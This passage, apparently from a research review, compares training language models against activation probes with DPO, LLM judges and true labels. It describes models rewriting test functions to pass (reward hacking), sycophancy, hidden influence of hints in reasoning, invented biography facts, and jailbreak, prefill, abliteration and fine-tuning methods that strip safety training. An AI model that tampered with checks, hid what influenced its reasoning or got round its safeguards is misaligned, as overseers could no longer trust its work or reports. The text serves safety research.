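The middle row averages results from four ways of forcing an early search, in runs that used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The runs with the penalty used GRPO. Without a penalty, GRPO lowered search safety more than PPO did, so the table probably understates what the penalty achieved. The penalty restored safety only to a level at which most queries under the trigger are still unsafe. It also brought the ratings of whole answers back to about their original level or above, while refusal in Llama ended at 74.8, down from 79.2. Yang and colleagues report minimal loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

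The direction for Qwen is the difference between activations on the same harmful requests with and without the trigger. Llama rarely searched on harmful requests without the trigger, so its direction is the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. In the paper as printed, adding the direction makes queries safer in the steering experiments, but the same direction counts as harmful in the penalty, so the two presumably use opposite signs.

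The penalty did no more than undo the damage, possibly because it applies only when the activation falls on the harmful side. In the Qwen run, about 65% of training queries met this condition during the first 25 steps, but fewer than 1% did by step 50, so the penalty was almost never active for the remaining 150 steps. Steering the original Qwen model along the same direction had raised its score to 64.5, so the direction can have a larger effect than the penalty produced.

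All the questions in these runs were harmless. Adding 8,000 harmful requests gave comparable results. Training on 32,000 harmful requests with the penalty but no reward for answers failed completely. The model either stopped searching or sent the search engine the word "query". Both responses avoid harmful searches, and the training did not reward useful ones.

The overhead is 0.3% of each step's computation because the frozen copy processes the text only up to the search marker. The evidence is still limited because Yang and colleagues ran each configuration once and used the same triggers for diagnosis and the final test. They found the loss of safety in models of up to 32 billion parameters but tried the penalty only on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models.

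### Fewer false claims

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, chose a behaviour that is laborious to check, the factual accuracy of long answers. An answer about a historical figure can contain dozens of claims, and verifying them means searching the web for each one. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (February 2026), does this checking once, trains probes to predict the results, and uses the probes as the reward.

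Gemma-3-12B wrote about 77,000 answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted nearly 5 million claims from them and checked these with web search. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest. Prasad and colleagues then had Gemma keep, correct or retract each unsupported claim. Gemini judged that 15% of the corrections fixed the error and 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing. About 489,000 graded corrections and 138,000 graded retractions became the training data for the two reward probes.

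As the finished system writes an answer, the detection probes flag claims. For each flagged claim, the model writes a correction or retraction, the system inserts it into the answer, and the model continues from there. During reinforcement learning, a retraction receives at most about two thirds of the reward for a good correction, and an adjustable penalty on retractions steers the model towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

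The charge matters, as the course of training shows. These are the shares of correctly flagged false claims that the model resolved, averaged over three random seeds:

| Training step | Corrected | Retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% |

The model first learned to retract claims, which requires no knowledge of the truth. By step 60, it resolved about as large a share of the claims as it did at the end of training. Over the other 300 steps, it mostly replaced retractions with corrections, which are more useful to a reader, and gradually made fewer false claims.

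The overall result is a fall of 58% in false claims, which has three parts:

| | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model with corrections inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the claims resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the 10 points remain if the trained model is used without probes. The 13 points are the false claims that corrections or retractions resolved, minus the true claims they spoiled. The largest part, 35 points, comes from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after an inserted passage admits a mistake. The model also makes slightly fewer claims altogether, 59 per answer instead of 64.

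Much of this reduction doesn't depend on the training. The original Gemma already made about 31% fewer false claims when the same probes flagged its claims and its own untrained corrections were inserted. About 25 of those points came from the effect on later text. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 27 points. A small part of that gain comes from using the reward probes to choose among 32 candidate corrections. With a single candidate, the overall reduction is about 57%.

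The training also made the model more willing to give up true claims, which the 58% figure doesn't show. When the detector wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model stood by it 37% of the time. After training, it practically never did. This is because keeping a claim earns no reward, even if the claim is true. As long as about 85% of flags are right, the loss is limited to around one true claim per answer. In most other settings, a model that gives way whenever someone challenges it would be a poor result, and Papadatos and Freedman tried to remove this same tendency.

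Other side effects were small. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In about 3% of answers, an early, mistaken insertion disrupted the rest of the answer. In one, the model discussed a real court case and then repeatedly retracted what it had written, saying it did not know the case. Gemini supplied the labels and also graded the results using the same prompts. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, but any systematic error in Gemini's judgments would affect both the training and the test.

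#### The cost comparison

Prasad and colleagues describe their reward as about 90 times cheaper per intervention than Gemini with web search, the source of their labels. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, and they estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,064. Each step had 32,768 corrections and retractions, so their estimate works out to 3.5 cents per Gemini grade.

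The comparison leaves out the cost of making the probes. Gemini had already graded about 659,000 corrections and retractions before training began. At 3.5 cents each, these labels would have cost around $23,000, and including them reduces the ratio from 90 to about 13. Checking the 5 million claims added to the cost, although a Gemini-based reward would also have needed a detector to choose which claims to correct. Developers can reuse the probes in many training runs, and each reuse brings the ratio closer to 90. The dollar amounts are rough. In an article on Goodfire's website, Prasad and colleagues put the cost of an entire run at about $2,500, which is less than the paper's figure for the rewards alone.

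Gemma itself could serve as a cheaper judge by grading its own corrections in words. Prasad and colleagues had the original model write 256 corrections or retractions for each flagged claim, then compared the probes' choice with Gemma's own. The probes' choice resolved 34% of the false claims and Gemma's resolved 22%. The activations evidently contain information about errors that the model fails to use when asked for a grade. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the model may be uncertain whether the task calls for facts or invention, that earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, or that the parts of the network that check facts may have little influence on the parts that write.

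### Less tampering with tests

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing the intended task. To study it, Wu and Tang (April 2026) gave small models programming problems and permission to rewrite the function that tests their solutions, but never mentioned this as a way to succeed. They acknowledge that removing the permission would be the simplest remedy, but leaving it in place makes every instance of cheating easy to recognise.

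The 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 went through the same three phases in all five runs of each model. For the first ten steps or so, the models rewrote the tests in many answers but gained nothing, because the new tests still checked the solution, which was wrong. They then mostly stopped tampering and tried to solve the problems. From about step 25, they began tampering again, now replacing the checks with statements that just print a message, so any solution passed. This soon dominated training. Wu and Tang call the return to tampering a rebound.

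Their explanation is that honest work earned too little reward during the middle phase. The GRPO formula shows why this would matter. Suppose all 16 answers in a group compile, but only one passes, and it does so by tampering. Its advantage is 3.9. If eight honest answers also pass, its advantage falls to 0.9. The same tampering therefore has more than four times the effect on the model when no honest answer in the group passes.

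Two experiments support the explanation. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly and never rebounded, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still rebounded. Wu and Tang also capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Tampering became dominant sooner when the cap was lower. These results suggest that a penalty is most needed on problems near the limit of a model's ability, where honest successes are rare.

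The proposed penalty, Advantage Modification, uses the shortcut direction from the previous section to reduce the reward of answers that score above their group's average. The table compares it with other methods. The tampering rates come from tests in which the model could still rewrite the checks, and the shares of problems solved come from tests in which it could not.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: tampering | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: tampering | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
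|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Steering during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from an LLM judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests never writable in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

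The multiplicative form did best on both models and recovered most of the programming ability lost to tampering, but its tampering rates remained well above those of models that had never been able to cheat in training. Wu and Tang chose the strength of the penalty by comparing values on Phi-4-mini, so the result for that model may look better than it should. The same strength also worked on three other models, including Qwen3-4B, where the tampering rate fell from 79.0% to 18.1%, and Qwen3-8B, where it fell from 75.2% to 16.0%.

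Steering also uses the shortcut direction, but removes it from the activations while the model writes its training answers. Wu and Tang attribute steering's weaker effect to the parameters, which can still change in ways that bypass the blocked direction. Another explanation is that the direction indicates tampering more than it causes it. In that case, removing the direction would do little to prevent tampering, but a penalty could still work.

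The LLM judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, came much closer to the activation penalty, with a difference of 7 to 9 points. Its prompt asked a general question about whether the answer exploited the evaluator and didn't describe the trick. A more specific question might have closed the gap, so this result is weak evidence about which signal is better in principle.

### The labels behind the signals

All four methods start from labelled or deliberately contrasted text, in very different amounts.

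| Study | Examples behind the reward signal | Network whose activations are read | Baseline trained directly on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadatos and Freedman | 398 answers | Separate reward model | None |
| Yang and colleagues | 600 harmful requests | Frozen copy of the original model | None |
| Prasad and colleagues | About 627,000 graded attempts | Frozen copy of the original model | Supervised fine-tuning, one run |
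| Wu and Tang | 60 sentence pairs | Policy during training | None |

In the first three studies, the probe read a network that training could not change, so their success provides little evidence about what would happen if the probe read the policy itself. Wu and Tang used the policy's activations but measured success by counting rewritten tests, which doesn't show whether the policy had learned to make the remaining cheats score low.

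The missing baselines would have been feasible. Papadatos and Freedman could have used their labelled answers to retrain the reward model. Yang and colleagues could have mixed examples of safe searches into the training data. Wu and Tang could have labelled every answer during training with a short program that checks whether the answer rewrites the tests.

Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the data used to train their reward probes. With the detector running and corrections inserted, false claims fell by 39% for the fine-tuned model, 31% for the original model and 58% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Without the insertions, the fine-tuned model made as many false claims as the original. The results favour the probes, but the comparison is uneven. Fine-tuning apparently used only the 176,537 attempts that Gemini had graded as successful, since the number of training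 steps matches two passes over them, whereas the probes also learned from the roughly 480,000 failures. Reinforcement learning also processed about 11.8 million new attempts, 33 times as many examples as the fine-tuning run.

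## Does training against a probe beat training on the same labelled examples?

In the one direct comparison, which covered harmful requests, training against a probe beat training on the same labelled examples only when labels were scarce. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) compared two ways of training Mistral 7B on the same labelled answers, against probes and with direct preference optimisation (DPO). With 500 to 1,000 pairs of answers, training against a probe made the model less harmful than DPO did for the same loss of general ability. With 5,000 pairs, the two methods were about equal.

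The researchers put the probe's score into a loss and differentiated through it, as Wehner and Fritz did for toxic language. This is not reinforcement learning, so their results may not carry over to the reward penalties in the previous section.

### A loss that runs through the probe

In each of 50 training steps, the model writes answers to eight harmful and eight benign requests. A linear probe at layer 19 gives every token of these answers a score z = w · h + b, which is positive for harmful text. Training then minimises

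loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL

The first term is a hinge loss. A token scoring 0.6 has a loss of 1.6, one scoring −0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and one at −1 or below has zero loss. Above −1, the push along −w is equally strong at every score, so it does not weaken on the most harmful tokens as it does with Wehner and Fritz's penalty. The KL term keeps the model close to the original model on 1,000 ordinary requests with fixed answers. It does not cover harmful requests, so the model's text on those can change in any way that lowers the probe's score.

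Like Wehner and Fritz's loss, this training changes the activations at an answer's tokens rather than making some answers more probable, as a reward would. Here, however, the model writes the answers itself.

One direction may be too coarse for a property as varied as harm, so the researchers also trained against 16 probes at once and counted a token as harmful if any of them gave a positive score. When fitting the probes, they required a benign token to score low on all 16 and a harmful token to score high on only one, so each probe could specialise. The 16 probes mostly read non-linear features, which a small extra layer computes from the activations.

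Both starting models complied with harmful requests. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 had never learned to refuse them. Llama 3 8B Instruct had learned to refuse, so the researchers first removed its refusal direction, a procedure called abliteration.

### Frozen and refitted probes

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how much usable help an answer gives to a harmful request. On 100 test requests, the average score stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of frozen probe.

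The loss allows this because it also applies to answers to benign requests. It pushes every token's score below −1 and doesn't require harmful and benign text to score differently. Suppose harmful tokens average 1.5 and benign ones −1.5. The model can lower these averages to −1 and −4 by shifting all its activations by the same amount against w. This removes most of the loss, but the gap between the averages is still 3 and the model can write exactly what it wrote before. The researchers found this kind of shift. Harmful and benign activations moved together across the probe's fixed boundary and stayed separable.

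Refitting the probe removes the reward for such a shift, because a linear probe can always cancel a uniform shift by changing its offset b. After each model update, the researchers ran the original labelled answers through the changed model and continued training the probe on the new activations, which takes computation but no new labels. In the example, refitting would move the probe's boundary to the midpoint, −2.5, and the harmful tokens would score 1.5 again.

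The direction of the refitted probes also rotated over training, by up to about 90 degrees, at which point the new direction has no component along the original. Fitting a new probe from scratch after every update worked about as well as continuing from the old weights.

The probe learns from the dataset's answers, but the loss applies to the model's own, so a model could in principle keep writing harmful text and lower the loss by representing that text differently from other harmful text. The large drop in harmful answers suggests that this workaround was not the main thing the models learned.

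### The comparison with DPO

The researchers compared the methods on Mistral with 500, 750, 1,000 and 5,000 pairs, each consisting of a harmful and a benign answer to the same request. They tracked harmfulness and general ability during training, measuring ability as the average score on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. Training against refitted probes gave a better trade-off between the two than DPO at the three smaller dataset sizes. At every size, it also beat two methods that steer activations during generation.

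They then tested selected models on 40 new harmful requests, asked plainly and under two attacks. The suffix attack, GCG, adds 30 tokens to the end of the request, chosen by a search to make the model likely to begin its answer by offering a step-by-step guide. The prefill attack writes that opening into the model's answer and lets the model continue. The table gives the average harmfulness.

| Training | Mistral: plain | Mistral: suffix | Mistral: prefill | Llama: plain | Llama: suffix | Llama: prefill |
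|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 16 refitted probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
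| Meta's original safety training | | | | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The probes in this table were trained on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers, which did not have to be paired by request. This is a practical advantage over DPO, which needs both a harmful and a benign answer to the same request, because many requests in the dataset have only one or the other.

DPO with 750 pairs removed most of the harm from Mistral's answers to plain requests, but little of the harm under the prefill attack. This fits the idea that DPO mainly changed how answers begin, since the attack supplies the beginning of the answer. The attack had almost no effect on the model trained against refitted probes, which score every token of an answer.

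On Llama, DPO scores best under the suffix attack, at 0.03 against 0.07 for the 16 probes, but this is little evidence of safety because the same DPO model scores 0.52 when asked directly. The suffix also lowers the scores of the untrained models, from 0.76 to 0.34 for Llama, so it seems to spoil answers that a model would have given anyway. Because an attacker can choose the method, the highest of the three scores matters most. On Llama that is 0.73 for DPO with 750 pairs, 0.59 for Meta's own training, 0.22 for the linear probe and 0.07 for the 16 probes. The researchers add that neither attack was designed with probe training in mind, and that attackers have beaten other activation-based defences by targeting them specifically.

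The comparison holds the number of labels equal but little else. DPO trained on answers from the dataset, while the probes scored answers the model wrote as it trained. Probe training also used additional harmful and benign requests and the 1,000 ordinary exchanges for the KL term. Its KL weight was 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama, which suggests some tuning, whereas DPO used a β of 0.1 throughout. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Isolating the probe's contribution would require training both models on their own answers and varying only the source of the labels, as Wehner and Fritz did for toxic language.

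### What the models write instead

A low harmfulness score doesn't mean that the model refuses. In the selected models with refitted probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful requests. The researchers had another language model sort the answers into eight categories, and most of the formerly harmful ones had become evasive or broken:

- Some reinterpret the request. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally flavourful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.
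- Some only look like compliance. A script for secretly mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computer had plausible comments and settings but called functions that don't exist.
- Some are broken. Asked for a strategy for posting fake reviews, the model announced one and then counted from 1 to 61.

Broken text made up a large share of the answers, especially from Mistral.

This happens because the loss is zero wherever every token scores below −1, and a refusal, a recipe and a list of numbers can all meet that condition. The probe penalises one region of activation space but doesn't specify where activations should move instead. Supervised fine-tuning provides a target answer, token by token, and DPO provides a preferred answer to make more probable relative to the rejected one. Here, only the KL term could have kept answers to harmful requests readable, but it covers other requests. Neither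 model had a habit of refusing before training, so refusing was not an easy way to lower the loss.

StrongREJECT scores an incoherent answer and a good refusal as equally safe. The difference hardly matters when the user is malicious, but a person in distress who asks about suicide needs a coherent reply that points to help. A teacher asking about a crime for a lesson would at least want to know that the model had declined. The comparison with DPO doesn't capture this difference because it measured ability only on harmless tasks.

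The check for excessive caution has a similar limitation because it counts only refusals. On 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, the trained models refused at most 6%, compared with 1 to 2% for the starting models. But models that seldom refuse harmful requests would be expected to refuse few safe ones too. A better test would also count evasive and broken answers to safe prompts. The ability tests cover some of this and show a modest decline. Llama's score for following instructions fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with refitted probes, close to the 0.52 of Meta's original model.

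### Undoing the training

Anyone with an open model's parameters can try to remove its safety training. Abliteration does this with little compute to models that learned to refuse. It raised the harmfulness score of Meta's original Llama from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the four models trained against continuously refitted probes by only −0.03 to +0.07. The four models whose probes were refitted from scratch were less resistant, and the scores of three of them rose by 0.18 to 0.22.

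The models probably resist this partly because they almost never refused to begin with. The software tries 200 ways of removing refusal directions and keeps the one that leaves the fewest refusals. Searching instead for the direction that makes the models answer requests about bombs with recipes might work better, but nobody has reported trying it.

Further fine-tuning did far more damage. The researchers trained the safe versions of Llama on 400 ordinary conversations with no harmful content, for 75 small updates. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 for the model trained against 16 refitted probes, and to similar levels for the other three versions they tested. The same training moved Meta's original model from 0.11 to 0.12. When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, every model became harmful, including Meta's.

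The researchers suggest that probe training makes a small change to an unsafe model, and that further training easily overrides this change. Training on ordinary conversations may also weaken the model's evasions because it teaches the model to give full, coherent answers, and the evasions were neither. They did not run the test on the DPO models, so safety learned from labels may be just as fragile when the starting model is unsafe. Developers who adapt models to new tasks would have to repeat the probe training afterwards.

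### Honesty

The researchers also trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes at 16 layers. They had trained the probes on examples of a model lying because it was instructed to. They then tested Qwen3-14B on 100 prompts from MASK, the benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its neutral ones. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, 0.75 with several, and 0.70 with the 16 non-linear probes, with no loss of general ability.

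These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers evaluated the model after every step, up to 30 times, and reported the most honest version that kept 95% of its ability. They used the same 100 prompts to choose that version and to score it, so chance probably raised its score. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on each score is also about 0.1, so the ranking of the three detectors is uncertain, though the improvement over 0.47 looks real. The harmfulness results don't have the selection problem, because the researchers chose those models on one set of requests and tested them on another.

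The trained model's answers stayed coherent. In one test, the model played a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology and was asked to say in one word whether members had targeted critics. The original model said no and the trained model said yes. When asked for a forceful article arguing that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the trained model offered to help structure the argument but insisted that the animal had existed. Honesty may have been easier to train than refusal, since Qwen already answers honestly when nobody pressures it.

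The benchmark tests honesty, which is narrower than accuracy. The trained model's reply about *Tyrannosaurus* also states that the first skeleton was initially labelled *Diplodocus*, which appears to be invented. When a user asked for only a social media post arguing that the Earth is flat, the trained model wrote one debunking the idea, which counts as honest but is not what the user asked for.

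The study has no DPO baseline for honesty, the property for which activation-based training has the strongest case. It therefore shows that honesty improved, but not that training directly on the same labels would have improved it less.

### Using the probe only to label pairs

A probe can also extend a small set of labels to more data without making the trained model's activations part of the training objective. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, fitted a linear probe to 500 labelled pairs of answers, used it to pick the better answer in up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and then trained on those picks with DPO or a similar method. The model is trained only on text, and the labels are fixed before training starts, so the model gains nothing by shifting its activations. However, any mistakes the probe makes stay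 in the labels throughout training.

The experiments used models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three public preference datasets. One of these, HH-RLHF, covers helpfulness and harmlessness, so the results are only partly relevant to safety. The table shows the percentage of labels from each source that matched the original labels. In the self-judging rows, the model reads both answers and picks the better one.

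| Model and source of labels | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, probe | 57.7 | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, self-judging | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained classifier | 56.5 | 85.5 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, probe | 61.5 | 79.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, self-judging | 48.7 | 66.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, probe | 58.2 | 77.7 | 62.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, self-judging | 51.2 | 85.0 | 63.4 |
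| Qwen3-14B, self-judging | 47.2 | 89.9 | 71.2 |

The smallest models judge at chance even though their activations carry usable information, much as Prasad and colleagues found when Gemma graded its own corrections. The probe's advantage over self-judging shrinks as models grow. At 4 billion parameters, self-judging beats the probe on Nectar and equals it on UltraFeedback. The exception is HH-RLHF, where even the 14-billion-parameter model does no better than chance. The probe scores 58 to 62% there, which is close to the rate at which human annotators agree with one another (about 63%).

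The trained classifier is the fairest comparison, since it learned from the same 500 labels by adjusting parameters throughout the model. Galatolo and Beloucif report that the probe won two of three comparisons, all on the smallest model. The difference on HH-RLHF is within the margin of error, so the result is closer to one win, one tie and one ten-point loss. The probe was also 5 to 15 points less accurate when it judged a single answer instead of comparing two. This would matter more for a penalty with a fixed threshold than for GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt.

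#### How many labels make the probe unnecessary?

The next test compared DPO on probe labels with DPO on true labels, using HH-RLHF data. The probe was always trained on 500 true labels, while the other model was trained directly on 500 to 5,000. An LLM judge compared the two models' answers. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the probe-labelled model won and lost, and the rest are ties.

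| Model | 500 true labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 47 – 29 | 47 – 41 | 35 – 56 | 36 – 57 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38 – 38 | 33 – 39 | 30 – 56 | 26 – 66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41 – 30 | 40 – 34 | 33 – 51 | 27 – 62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34 – 30 | 36 – 30 | 30 – 43 | 27 – 59 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 – 30 | 29 – 27 | 15 – 47 | 13 – 60 |

With 500 labels each, the probe clearly helped on two models and made little difference on three. By 2,500 labels, direct training was better on all five.

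True labels may overtake the probe with even fewer examples than this comparison suggests. The listed settings for all preference training are one pass over the data, 64 pairs per update, and a learning rate that rises gradually over the first 100 updates. If those settings applied here, 500 true labels gave eight updates, all at less than a tenth of the full learning rate, and 5,000 labels gave 79. Training on the probe's labels took about 780 updates. Several passes over the 500 pairs would have been a fairer baseline. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers, by contrast, trained with DPO until the model's harmfulness stopped falling.

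Galatolo and Beloucif's most striking claim is that 500 labels and a probe can rival 50,000 true labels. The evidence comes largely from runs using IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less, and those runs look unreliable. With Llama-3.2-1B on Nectar, probe labels beat the full set of true labels by 73% to 1%, but random labels beat the probe labels by 69% to 12%. Random labels won on all five models on both Nectar and UltraFeedback, probably because training on informative labels damaged the models. Under plain DPO, 50,000 true labels beat the probe labels on every model and dataset, and human raters agreed in the two cases they examined.

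The method may still be useful where no judge is available. Using a dataset of preferences from people around the world, Galatolo and Beloucif found that a model's activations separated preferred from rejected answers right after its initial training, but much less after the developer's preference training. A probe for a community with unusual preferences would then work better on the earlier version of the model.

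### Matching activations or matching text

A third comparison needs neither a probe nor labelled answers. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) starts with questions that a model handles well when asked plainly. It then adds something that makes the model respond badly, such as a user's stated preference for a wrong answer, or a jailbreak, which is text wrapped around a harmful request to get the model to comply. The training aims to make the model behave as if the addition were absent.

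In the text version, the model answers the plain prompt, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the altered one. In the activation version, training minimises the squared distance between the activations on the two prompts:

loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(altered) − h₀(plain)‖²

where h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The sum covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable. No answer enters this loss.

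Both versions use the same pairs of prompts, so this comparison contrasts activations with text more cleanly than the one with DPO. It also includes larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model did not adopt the user's wrong answer, and the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on a set of clearly harmful requests.

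| Model | Resisted: before | DPO | Text | Activations | Jailbroken: before | DPO | Text | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 54.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 16.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 88.8 | 20.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.4 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 56.3 |
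| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 52.2 |

Matching activations did about as well as matching text on sycophancy but much worse on jailbreaks. On the three newer models, most of the attacks that had worked before still worked. Irpan and colleagues write that they were wrong to expect activation training to be either too hard to carry out or much more effective. In a summary for a general audience, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend matching text, which is also simpler to run.

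The loss's limited coverage probably explains some of the gap. A jailbreak that adds text at the end of the prompt leaves few shared tokens to match, sometimes little more than the formatting that closes the user's turn. The model can also draw on the jailbreak text while writing its answer, and the loss doesn't constrain that text's activations. Coverage also mattered in an experiment without training, in which the researchers copied activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B as it processed the altered one. The model resisted the user's wrong answer 86% of the time when they copied activations at every layer and position, and 65% of the time when they did so at a single layer.

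Activation matching had fewer side effects. Gemini answered 98% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests before training, 95% after matching activations, 73% after matching text and 64% after DPO. Part of the reason is that activation matching changed the model less. But the model also didn't produce broken text. When a jailbreak asked for a cocky expert who never declines, the text-trained model gave a standard refusal, while the activation-trained one stayed in character and explained why it wouldn't give the recipe. This fits the explanation above for the broken answers, because activation matching trains the model towards activations known to lead to a good answer, and a probe provides no such target.

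The two losses also change the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, matching text made the activations on the two prompts less similar, and matching activations barely raised the probability of the plain answer's exact words. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends activation matching to the outputs of attention and other components inside each layer, and reports that all the activation-based versions make a similar correction in the middle layers, different from the one produced by training on text. Applying both losses to Gemini at once gave about the same result as the text loss alone, possibly because the activation loss had a very small weight.

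Training a model to match text has a drawback that these tests don't measure. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT OSS to reason and answer as though a misleading hint were absent. When the hint still changed an answer after training, the models mentioned it less often than before, which made its influence harder to notice from their reasoning. The plain answer never mentions a hint, so copying it teaches a model not to mention hints as well as not to follow them.

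The alternative uses reinforcement learning and bases the reward only on how often the model follows the hint. If the model picks the hinted option in 40% of its answers with the hint and 5% without, an answer that follows the hint earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns +0.14, regardless of what the answer says about the hint. This method largely preserved the model's mentions of the hint, and it reduced hint-following on new kinds of hint at least as well as training the model to match text. It needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for matching text, but the model had to write 256 answers to each.

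Imran and colleagues expect activation matching to encourage the same silence, though they did not test this. The effect could well be weaker, because the activation-matching loss applies only to the prompt and does not penalise the reasoning.

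## How do probes compare with LLM judges and true labels during reinforcement learning?

One benchmark has compared probes, LLM judges and true labels in the same kind of reinforcement learning. When used as a plain penalty, neither the probe nor the judge reliably stopped the model from cheating. True labels with random errors added did as well or better, even though their accuracy was similar or lower. After Wong and colleagues redesigned the monitors, the judge worked on both of the other tasks they tried, and the probe worked on only one. All the results come from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first, so they may not hold for larger models.

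The paper's conclusions have changed between versions. The first version, from December 2025, had only a programming task and three runs of 200 steps per setting. Without a monitor, the trained model cheated on about 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it tampered with the tests but also solved the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the version for the ICLR 2026 conference, added a medical task and reported that the best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The newest version has three tasks and ten runs of up to 400 steps per setting, and Wong and colleagues now conclude that no intervention fully prevented reward hacking without affecting performance. The results below come from this version unless dated otherwise.

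### Three tasks with a loophole

In the coding task, the model solves medium and hard programming exercises. The prompt names the function that will run the tests, so the model can replace the real tests by writing its own function with that name.

In the medical task, the model answers questions that patients sent to a website. Each one ends with a leading question that suggests a diagnosis, which is correct half the time. The reward is 1 if the answer agrees with a physician's reply, and 0.5 if it agrees with the patient's wrong suggestion instead. This imitates a grader biased towards agreement. The model becomes more sycophantic during training even though correct answers get twice the reward.

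The third task is to write a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward depends mainly on the number of factual claims (up to 15), the share that Wikipedia supports, and the writing quality. The loophole doubles the weight on the number of claims, and the model responds by inventing facts.

A coding run counts as hacking if cheating answers outnumber correct ones during training, or if the share of correct answers falls below half the original model's share. For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues measure the share of test answers that exploit the loophole.

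### The monitors before training

The true labels come from the programs and graders that define each task. To imitate a less accurate monitor, Wong and colleagues flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of these labels at random.

Like the coding probe described earlier, the other two probes were trained on examples unrelated to their tasks. The medical probe was trained on sycophantic personas and the biography probe on labelled hallucinations. The standard judge was Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family. Its instructions described reward hacking and the grading process in general terms but didn't mention the loophole. The judge and the coding probe both had thresholds meant to give 5% false positives. The judge's threshold came from labelled answers to the task itself and the probe's from unrelated data, which gave the judge a small advantage.

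Before training, the probe and the judge were about equally good at telling hacks from other answers. These are their AUROCs, along with those of probes trained on hacks from the task itself:

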